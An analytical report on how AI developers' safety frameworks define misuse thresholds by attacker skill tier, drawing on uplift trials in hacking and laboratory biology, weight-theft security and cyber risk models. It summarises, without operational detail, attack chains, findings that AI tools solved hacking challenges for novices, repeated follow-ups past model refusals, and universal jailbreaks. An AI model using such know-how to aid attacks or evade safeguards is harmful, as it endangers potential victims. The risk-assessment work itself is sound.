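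For weapons, Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain the most from the model are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. This is reasonable, but the argument works only if stolen weights rarely reach those people by other means. A criminal group with no interest in biology could steal the weights and sell them, or publish them for anyone to use.

For cyberattacks, the company accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft, and concludes that higher security would probably hold back innovation too much to be worthwhile. A strength of this reasoning is that it doesn't depend on states being few or uninterested, since even a few state attempts can account for most of the expected thefts. But to weigh security against innovation, the company still needs at least a rough idea of how likely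 a theft is and how much harm would follow.

Google DeepMind recommends RAND's SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, but says the whole field would have to adopt it. Anthropic also separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it can't commit to alone. These recommendations start with opportunistic theft by individuals and small teams. For models that help with novel weapons, they cover well-resourced attackers, at roughly SL4. For models that automate research, they cover teams backed by top-tier states and malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive.

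One of Anthropic's exclusions applies to developers that a credible safety regime holds to the same standards. They wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. This exclusion doesn't depend on capability, so a very capable organisation could be out of scope while a weaker one outside the regime would still count.

To guard against chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the attackers the ASL-3 security standard covers. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought theft was less likely to lead to this than a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards). Anthropic added that the "relatively small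 number of employees" capable of theft didn't significantly affect the risk.

This argument relies on the number of people in the tier but gives no figure. Suppose 100 employees could steal the weights. If each has a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a theft that year is about 0.01%. If each has a one in ten thousand chance, it is about 1%. One thief who posts the weights online could give as many people a model without safeguards as a jailbreak would, so the small number of employees isn't enough reason to ignore insiders. Anthropic's comparison with jailbreaks is a better reason. If there is a 10% chance that someone finds a universal jailbreak, an extra 1% from insiders changes little. But this reason becomes weaker as a company gets better at stopping jailbreaks.

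OpenAI describes the harm behind its High threshold as terror attacks "by non-state actors", which leaves out states. It gives no reason there, but a likely one is that a state with a weapons programme already employs people who know more than a novice could learn from the model.

The EU code lets each company set its own security goal. The company must name the attackers it intends to stop, in light of what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The list must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders, and states belong on it only if the company expects them to attack.

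### The numbers that are missing

None of the companies gives a head count, an attempt rate or a probability for the attackers in its thresholds. The closest is a footnote in Anthropic's policy, which gives "hundreds" as an example of the number of world-leading specialists. That figure covers people a team might want to recruit, so it doesn't show how many teams want a weapon.

Google DeepMind comes closest to using an attempt rate. When it decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it may consider whether past data suggest "a high (or low) likelihood of attempted misuse". Where attempts have been common, safeguards have to be stronger. But a model with a new capability has no history of misuse. OpenAI similarly says in its framework that significant safeguards may be needed against "harms that have never been realized".

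The companies define the damage more precisely than its likelihood. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. But OpenAI describes the risk at its High threshold only as a significantly increased "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, and doesn't say how large an increase would be significant.

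Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". A laboratory test can help estimate how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success. But expected harm also depends on the number of attempts, which the company has to estimate from another source or by judgement.

The EU code goes further and requires companies to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm from each major risk. However, it accepts either a verbal score such as "moderate" or a numerical range, so a company can comply without giving a number for any group of attackers.

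### What a novice threshold assumes

Each novice is much less dangerous than an expert, so a threshold for novices makes most sense if there are very many of them. To use invented figures, suppose ten million people have the relevant basic training and one in a million of them tries to make a weapon in a given year, which gives ten attempts. If a model raises each attempt's chance of success by one percentage point, it adds 0.1 expected attacks a year.

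Suppose also that 1,000 experts could develop a novel weapon, and that each is as unlikely to try as a novice. That gives 0.001 expected attempts a year. Even if the model raises an expert's chance of success by 50 percentage points, it adds only 0.0005 expected attacks a year through experts, 1/200 of what it adds through novices.

Counting the damage from each attack can reverse this order. If an attack by a novice kills 1,000 people and one by an expert kills a million, the model adds 100 expected deaths a year through novices and 500 through experts. OpenAI draws roughly this contrast when it associates the expert threshold with possible millions of deaths. A threshold for experts can therefore make sense even if hardly any of them would misuse a model.

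The result depends heavily on what fraction of people try. If only one novice in 100 million does, the model adds 0.001 novice attacks and one expected death a year, and the novice threshold matters far less than the expert threshold. The frameworks don't estimate this fraction, although the priority they give to novices depends on it.

Anthropic's threshold for teams depends on how many well-funded groups want a novel weapon and can't find a specialist. Only hundreds of suitable specialists exist, so most groups seeking one would probably fail to recruit one. A model that could do the specialist's work would remove this obstacle for every group with access to it, so the number of capable groups could rise suddenly. But if no well-funded group wants a novel weapon and lacks a specialist, the model adds almost nothing to the risk.

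### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which is a CB-1 capability, but that it did not have CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic argued that the rarity of expert talent limits the development of novel weapons, and that Mythos 5.1 couldn't functionally replace that talent. It held this view "with some uncertainty". It gave direct access to the model only to vetted people and organisations, which reduces the number of possible attackers.

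Three months earlier, in its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic also placed the model below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", the kind of attackers CB-2 covers. The model stayed below the threshold because CB-2 requires it to replace a specialist the team lacks, which is more than helping the team. The threshold for known weapons requires only significant help. If Anthropic had used that test for well-resourced teams too, Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the threshold, so the amount of help a threshold requires can matter as much as the attacker it names.

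Whether a threshold counts as crossed also depends on the burden of proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It explained that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training, though it hadn't shown that the model provided such uplift. If Anthropic had applied the same rule to Mythos 5 and CB-2, an unclear judgement might have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

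### Why the companies stop at capability

The companies' main explanation is that the science isn't ready. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because risk assessment for AI is still developing. OpenAI combines test results with "holistic judgment", and tracks a capability only if it can measure it. Relying on capability tests has a practical advantage, because a company can run them before release.

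The objection to capability thresholds is that they don't measure risk, because two models with the same capability can pose very different risks if one is open to everyone and the other only to a few vetted laboratories. The companies partly accept this, since they assess safeguards separately from capabilities. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's sections on safeguards for generally not specifying a level of assurance, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that company's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

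Anthropic has moved furthest towards assessing risk directly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) matched capability levels with the safeguards required to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also committed to assessing the risk that remains after safeguards in Risk Reports published every three to six months.

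The August 2026 report disclosed that between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 contractors had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop "even CB-1 threat actors". No capability threshold could have detected this failure, because the models were no more capable on these platforms than elsewhere. The risk was higher because tens of thousands of people could use the models without the filters.

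If one contractor in a million wanted to build such a weapon, there was about a 5% chance that the group included anyone who did. If one in ten thousand did, the expected number was five. The blog review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's ratings worsened for two of its four types of risk, including known chemical and biological weapons, but neither went above "low". A "low" rating is easier to defend if the true proportion is close to one in a million. The 133 million exchanges are probably the best evidence on this, because a contractor who wanted the model's help with a weapon would have had to ask for it.

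## Uplift trials that sort participants by skill

Company thresholds for novices depend on how much a model helps people with little training, and uplift studies can measure this. The strongest of these studies are randomised controlled trials, which randomly give some participants access to AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike. If one group does much better than luck could explain, the AI is probably the reason. Researchers who repeat the comparison at several skill levels get a separate estimate of uplift for each.

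Few uplift trials sort participants by skill, and most of those that do are small. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts about 16 uplift studies, seven of which looked at misuse by attackers. The median study had 110 participants. Most researchers recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. Researchers didn't expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons.

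### A hacking trial with two levels of skill

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried to break into practice systems. Half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

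The trial covered attackers below expert level, and the researchers sorted participants into skill tiers. They mainly compared novices with "technical participants". A follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity. The tasks formed three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that made up a complete attack.

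On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody in either tier finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could fairly easily produce differences of that size.

A trial of this size can't measure such effects precisely. Suppose novices were half of the participants, so that about 39 had AI and 39 didn't, and AI raised their completion rate from 20% to 38%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from about −2 to +38 points. An equally large technical group would have a similarly wide interval around its 5-point effect. With intervals this wide, the true effect could easily be the same in both tiers, or larger for the technical participants.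 Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence that novices gain more as limited.

Two other studies suggest the same thing, but neither is conclusive. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, named after a slang term for attackers who run other people's tools without understanding them, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, and those who had AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour competition in which about 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among the lower-ranked teams. But teams registered as either AI-assisted or human-only, so the AI-assisted teams may have been better prepared to begin with.

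### Help with starting, and help with speed

In the RAND trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to give them some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, without helping them equally at every step.

If this also happens outside the laboratory, people who would once have given up in the first hour might become attackers. AI could then raise the tier population, *N*, as well as affecting the success probability, *p*. A trial can't detect a rise in *N*, because everyone in it has agreed to take part and received a target from the researchers.

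Speed could affect the attempt rate, *a*. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't statistically significant either. An attacker who works 2.2 times faster can make 2.2 times as many attempts in the same period, which multiplies the expected successes by 2.2 even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Because the comparison covers only people who finished, it would understate the speedup if AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have failed.

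The participants used models with safeguards. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times. The estimates therefore apply to the models as the public would have used them. An attacker using stolen weights, or a downloaded model with its safeguards removed, wouldn't lose time to refusals.

### How quickly the hacking result dated

RAND published the trial in May 2026 and the follow-up in June. For the follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model write and run programs on its own. Using versions of Claude available in April, it solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total. The person in charge needed no real knowledge of hacking and mostly dealt with stalled processes. In the trial, human participants had eight hours and the best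 chatbots of August 2025, and almost never solved the harder challenges.

On these challenges, a novice who can install the tool will now do about as well as a technical participant, because the tool leaves little for either to do. The 18-point and 5-point figures come from people who asked a chatbot for advice and then carried it out themselves, and an attacker would no longer use AI that way.

The practice systems had no defenders who could notice an intruder and respond, so the results don't show that a novice can now break into a well-run company. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders, and they point out that AI may be helping defenders too. But models have kept improving. In December 2026, Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reported that two OpenAI models had completed an AISI test that simulates the network of a company producing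 sensitive commercial research.

The trial's results for the group without AI are much less out of date than the rest. They show how rarely people of this skill can complete the harder chains on their own, which hasn't changed. Researchers can compare each new model with this group for a few dollars, as Sperisen and colleagues did, instead of spending months on a new trial. The comparison works only for tasks that a model can carry out from start to finish, which rules out most laboratory work.

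### Novices in a biology laboratory

Trials in biology used to be very small. Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 partly because of its tests of AI help with acquiring bioweapons, and tests of this kind typically had eight to ten participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and all of them could search the internet. A randomly chosen 77 could also use large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

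Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group of participants each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the novices' chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

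Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

Results on other measures were more favorable to the AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that was significant by the usual standard. But this comparison excludes people who dropped out, so the two groups may no longer be alike. It would also fail the stricter standard that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends for new causal claims, under which a result at least this strong should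 occur in fewer than 1 in 200 trials if the AI made no difference. The observed figure was about 5 in 200.

After seeing the data, the researchers also decided to pool the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. When they divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get further, even though it didn't help more of them finish.

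### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Many people had expected a larger effect because AI had performed well on written biology tests. A popular explanation for the smaller result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. The participants' ratings fit this explanation, since both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

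In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found another cause. In one of the core tasks, participants had to choose the right materials from a list before starting laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most people failed during the laboratory work. But many of the 56 had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

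Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of all 56. The 29 may have been unusually able, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. Still, much of the failure came before any lab work, partly because the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could well find a larger effect. Bad advice is therefore a less lasting obstacle for novices than a lack of tacit knowledge would be.

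### Novices at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference in a study that needed no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several mid-2025 models and others only the internet. The group with AI averaged just over 17% accuracy, compared with about 5% for the internet-only group.

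Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. The researchers had results from experts without AI on four problem sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The models often did better without a novice than with one, so the novices didn't get the models' best performance.

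The interval excludes 1 by a wide margin, but the design is weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had a science background and could program, did the coding problems, usually one each. Some participants found a few of the questions online. AI gave no advantage on one problem set, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. This suggests that much of AI's value on the other problems came from finding the right information, although the researchers had also mistakenly left out part of the instructions for the set where AI gave no advantage.

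The two biology studies used many of the same models, so the difference between their results comes mostly from the tasks and the people. Someone who read only the computer study would conclude that AI makes novices as good as experts, while someone who read only the laboratory trial would conclude that it hardly helps them. To make a weapon, an attacker needs the knowledge and must also be able to do the laboratory work. A large gain in knowledge may therefore add little to the chance of success while the attacker can't do the laboratory work, but may suddenly matter a great deal once they can.

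### Who counts as a novice

| Study | Field | Who counted as a novice |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Hacking | People below the "technical" tier |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory biology | People with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience; 81% were undergraduates |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology on a computer | People who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments |

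The label "novice" covers very different people. Half of the novices in the laboratory trial were studying biology or a related science. Some of those in the computer study were graduate students in science or had experience testing AI models. A biology novice who can program has little in common with a hacking novice who can't.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) sorts 41 competitors by hacking skill into 12 with zero expertise, ten novices, 16 intermediates and three experts. It also rates their experience with AI on a separate scale, where nine count as experts. A single scale of hacking skill would not show that a beginner at hacking is very good at using AI, which matters more as models do more of the work.

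The novices in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds have a basic technical background, and many participants in the laboratory trial had less training than that. The trial therefore probably understates what people at the companies' thresholds could do, with or without AI. It isn't clear whether it also understates how much AI would help them, because they would be better at spotting wrong advice but would also need less advice.

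The meaning of "uplift" also varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from AI, AISI uses it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement between one version of a model and the next. The guidelines advise researchers to treat each result as evidence about one configuration of people, tasks and model. An assessor who uses several trials to fill in one row of a risk table should first check that they measured the same thing in the same kind of people.

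### Volunteers and attackers

A trial measures how much AI changes volunteers' success at a task that stands in for part of an attack. The volunteers stand in for a capability tier, but they differ from real attackers, and some of these differences raise the measured effect while others lower it.

The laboratory trial made some things much easier than they would be for a terrorist. The participants had a working laboratory with all the materials supplied, and they didn't have to hide their work from the police. They did the steps as separate exercises and never had to combine them into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show whether anyone could set up a laboratory or carry out such a project independently.

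Other conditions made success harder. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, and couldn't study the subject at home or ask another person for help. A real group could take two years, post questions on a forum and pay a student for advice. Participants in the hacking trial had only eight hours, whereas even RAND's weakest category of attacker has several days.

A trial also can't measure persistence, because the researchers decide when it ends. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, although they were paid by the hour. Attackers who fail may give up sooner, or may keep trying for years. The most persistent attackers could account for most of the danger, and a sample of students contains few if any people like them.

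These trials don't measure intent. Everyone in them wanted to earn some money or take part in research, so the results can't show how many people with the same skills want to do harm. An assessor has to get the population of each tier from another source. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* makes a similar point about the laboratory trial, that working out what it means for biosecurity requires judgments about factors outside the trial.

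When a trial measures only one stage of an attack, the ratio by which AI raises success carries over to the whole attack better than the gain in percentage points. Suppose an attack has a laboratory stage and three other stages, each of which has an independent 50% chance of success. All three succeed 12.5% of the time. If AI raises success at the laboratory stage from 10% to 20%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 1.25% to 2.5%. The gain falls from 10 percentage points to 1.25, but the chance of success still doubles. An assessor should therefore take the ratio from a trial and look for the starting probability elsewhere. This works only if AI has no effect on the other stages, and it may well help with some of them.

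### What no successes among 75 people can show

When a task is very hard, a trial may end without a single success. This is only weak evidence that people in that tier can't do the task, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 75 volunteers try a task with AI and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 4%, the chance of all 75 failing would be 0.96 to the power of 75, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the result is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to about 4%. If the tier contains 10,000 people and each makes one attempt, anywhere from none to about 400 of them could succeed.

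Adding volunteers would lower the upper limit on the success rate only slowly. If none of them succeed, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of volunteers. To show that fewer than one person in 10,000 can do the task, the researchers would need no successes among about 30,000 volunteers, three times the number of people in the tier.

The same problem affects the comparison between the groups. Suppose the true success rate is 0.1% without AI and 3% with it. In a population of 10,000, AI would raise the expected number of successful people from 10 to 300. Yet a trial with 75 people in each group would have about a 9% chance of recording no successes in either, and might then be reported as finding no uplift.

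All these limits assume that the volunteers are a random sample of the tier. If real attackers are more capable or more persistent than the students who volunteered, even 4% may be too low.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by measuring progress as well as success. Hong and colleagues learned more from 22 intermediate steps than from nine completed sequences. But to estimate a probability of success from partial progress, an assessor has to assume how the remaining steps would go, and for the hardest tasks nobody in the trial has completed those steps.

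### Why nobody can run a trial on states

The participants in the hacking trial correspond at best to RAND's two lowest categories, OC1 and OC2, in which one person works alone. From OC3 up, the attackers are mostly teams, so a trial would have to compare many teams with AI to many teams without it.

A trial with two groups of 75 teams would need 1,500 professionals and up to $150 million at OC3, where each team has ten professionals and up to $1 million. At OC5 it would need 150,000 people and up to $150 billion. Hardly anyone with OC5 skills works outside a few governments, and those governments would not let researchers watch these people work. A trial with fewer teams would cost less, but with two or three in each group, chance could easily hide even a very large effect.

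Researchers can study individual experts. Stanford's *Calling for top cyber talent* offers hackers $2,000 for about ten hours of work in a study of how they solve difficult problems. Experts differ a lot, so it would be sensible to give each one matched tasks with and without AI and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with their ten participants who had no science background.

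Trials can understate how much AI helps experts when they already succeed often without it. If experts complete a task 80% of the time without AI, it can add at most 20 percentage points. This may partly explain the smaller advantage for strong teams in the hacking competition. Harder tasks, or measurements of time and cost, would give a fairer measure of the benefit.

Expert participants are a poor stand-in for a state, because a large intelligence operation depends on coordination, access and secret tools as well as individual skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that uplift to groups and institutions matters for some threats, but the trials described above all measured individuals. Assessors have no measurements of uplift for state attackers and can't expect to get any.

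### Measurement against opinion

Because the trials have so many limitations, an assessor might ask experts instead, and the laboratory trial offers a rare test of that alternative. A group of specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, had forecast that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it.

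The trial showed that specialists had overestimated what novices could do with AI by a factor of five. They forecast that 27% of the AI group would succeed, but only four of the 77 people in it did. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million.

The forecasters may have been right about how much AI multiplies the success rate, even though they were wrong about the rates themselves. They expected a ratio of 2.25, and the trial's measured interval extends to 2.62. Each group had only a few successes, so the data don't support a much firmer conclusion.

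A measured effect for one tier is still better evidence than an opinion about it, because other researchers can check what produced the effect. Rodriguez and colleagues could find from the notebooks that many failures had come from bad advice. Nobody can check an expert's score of 3 out of 5 this way. The researchers also reported how uncertain their result was, and anyone who disagrees can repeat the experiment.

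Even a wide interval can be enough for a decision. For example, a company might add safeguards only if a model at least triples novices' chance of success at a typical laboratory task. The pooled estimate for mid-2025 models has an upper limit of 2.62 times, so the company could have decided that those models fell short. It couldn't apply that result to a 2026 model. An expert who has seen the new model's answers may be a better guide than an old trial.

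## SaferAI's cyber risk models built on the five categories

Nobody can run uplift trials on criminal syndicates or states, so numbers for the upper categories have to come from records of past attacks and expert judgement. Murray and colleagues combined the two in their report on cyberattacks, which the research organisation SaferAI published in December 2025. It is the most explicit attempt yet to put counts on RAND's categories. The researchers built nine risk models, each covering one kind of attack by one category of attacker, and estimated the worldwide annual damage from such attacks with and without AI.

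### Nine kinds of attack

| Scenario | Category | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Deceptive emails, then altered invoices |
| Data breach | OC2 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Bought passwords, then extortion over stolen data |
| Access broker | OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Emails that plant password-stealing software; sale of the passwords to other criminals |
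| Denial of service | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | A flood of traffic, sometimes with a ransom demand |
| Ransomware, smaller firm | OC3 | Firms with 75 to 250 employees | A flaw in internet-facing software, then theft and encryption of data |
| Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Firms with revenue of 250 million to 1 billion dollars | The same |
| Sabotage, smaller utility | OC4 | An electricity company with about 500,000 customers | Entry through office computers, then control of the grid's switches |
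| Sabotage, large utility | OC4 | An electricity company with 7 to 9 million customers | The same |
| Espionage | OC5 | A leading aerospace and weapons contractor | Malware that keeps rewriting itself |

None of the nine scenarios involves stealing model weights, the kind of theft RAND designed the categories for. The espionage scenario comes closest: a state's top-priority team steals missile and aircraft designs.

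RAND classifies operations, but Murray and colleagues need to count actors, so they define an OC3 actor as one whose operations reach OC3 at most. If they applied this rule strictly to OC4, it would exclude the strongest states, which run both OC4 and OC5 operations. They don't seem to do so, since their examples of OC4 attackers include Russian and Chinese hacking groups.

SaferAI favored common attacks when choosing scenarios and kept only those in which it expected AI to help noticeably. A finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine scenarios would therefore be weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

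They also dropped combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. This is sensible for modelling today's risk, but AI might make the biggest difference in these cases. If no amateurs attack power stations now, the number of actors is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that estimating an attack that doesn't yet happen is a different problem from estimating a change in an existing attack.

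Each model multiplies the number of actors (*N*), the attempts per actor (*a*), the probability that an attempt succeeds (*p*) and the damage per success. To estimate *p*, the researchers split an attack into up to 14 steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and assume that every step must succeed.

In the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, attackers without AI get into the network 60% of the time. They then run their software 50% of the time, gain administrator rights 70%, spread through the network 65% and do the final damage 80%. Multiplying these five figures gives an overall success rate of about 11%, which the researchers round to 10% elsewhere. Multiplying also compounds errors, so if the experts set each figure a tenth too high (66% instead of 60%, for example), the result would be 61% too high.

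### From 700 affiliates to ten groups

Murray and colleagues published the full calculation for this ransomware scenario as an example. Most ransomware comes from operators who write the software and let affiliates use it in return for a share of the ransom. The affiliates break into companies, and each affiliate group is one actor in the risk model.

| Step | Groups left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight leading operators | 700 | Data: one operator, LockBit, had 193 at its height. Assumption: 150 for each of the top three and 50 for each of the other five |
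| Groups of about ten people, treated as OC3 | 200 | Assumption: one third, rounded down |
| Groups that target firms of the right size | 80 | Assumption: 40%, close to a survey in which 39% of victims had revenue of 10 to 50 million dollars |
| Groups that both steal and encrypt data ("double extortion") | 32 | Data: about 40%, from one of several conflicting sources |
| Groups that enter through a flaw in internet-facing software | About 10 | Data: 29% in an industry survey |

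The weakest step is the starting figure. The researchers estimate that about 80 ransomware operators are active, but they count affiliates for only eight. If the other 72 had just ten affiliates each, the total would be 1,420 instead of 700, and the final count would be about 20 instead of ten. No data supports the one-third share of OC3 groups, which is the only step that connects the count to RAND's category.

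Even the steps based on data use survey figures for shares of attacks in place of shares of groups. If 29% of attacks begin with a software flaw, that could mean that 29% of groups always enter that way, or that every group does so in 29% of its attacks. If every group does, the model should have 32 groups, each making fewer attempts of this kind. The total number of attempts would be the same, so the error matters little for today's risk. It matters more for uplift, because the experts have to judge separately how many new groups AI would attract and how much more often each would attack.

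Murray and colleagues label the ends of the published range for the number of groups, 1 and 40, as the 5th and 95th percentiles. If those labels are right, there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 1 and a 5% chance that it is above 40.

For the low figure, they assume that 10% of affiliates are OC3 groups, 25% of those target the right firms and 20% of those use double extortion. For the high figure, the three shares are 50%, 50% and 70%. Both figures use 32% for the last step, while the central estimate uses 29%. This inconsistency hardly matters, because with 29% throughout, the high figure would be about 36 and the low one would still be 1.

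Setting three shares low together, or high together, matters more. If each low share is a 5th percentile and the three are independent, all three would be that low only once in 8,000 cases. Other combinations can produce an equally low total. Even counting those, the chance of a total that low is only about 0.4% if the uncertainty about each share follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the chance of a total as high as the high end is about the same. Under these assumptions, the 5th-to-95th percentile range would run from about 2 to 21.

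The published figures would be true percentiles only if the three shares always rose and fell together, so the range is too wide for the uncertainty it includes. It also leaves out an important uncertainty, because the starting figure of 700 stays fixed even though it could easily be off by a factor of two. It is safer to read 1 and 40 as low and high scenarios, with no probabilities attached.

### Two hundred attempts a year

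An attempt here means trying to exploit a flaw in a particular company's system. Scanning the internet for vulnerable companies doesn't count. Murray and colleagues found no direct data on how often groups make such attempts, because criminals don't publish their failures, so they produced three estimates instead.

One estimate of the number of attempts is based on the group's working time. If half of attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter take ten days, the average is 4.25 days, which the researchers rounded up to five. Six people working on attacks could then make six attempts a week. The researchers thought a group of ten couldn't manage that many, so they halved the number, which gave about 150 attempts a year. A second estimate, worked backwards from past successes, is 350 a year. The third assumes that a group needs one paid ransom a month to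 stay motivated. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a victim has a 30% chance of paying, that takes 400 attempts a year. The researchers settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

The estimate from past successes seems to mix up people and groups. The researchers multiply three to four successful attacks per person per year by ten people, then divide by the 10% success probability to get 350 attempts a year. But most of the underlying figures are for affiliates, and in the actor count an affiliate can be a group of ten. Elsewhere in the same calculation, the researchers assume about 3,000 people in 700 affiliates. At that ratio, three to six successes per affiliate is roughly one per person, which implies about 100 attempts a year for a group of ten. Two data points do concern individuals, both convicted LockBit affiliates with four to six successful attacks a year, but convicted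 criminals may have been unusually active.

The estimates of 350 and 400 also depend on the success probability. If attackers really succeed 20% of the time, half as many attempts would explain the same number of successes. An analyst who raises *p* without lowering *a* would therefore overestimate the damage.

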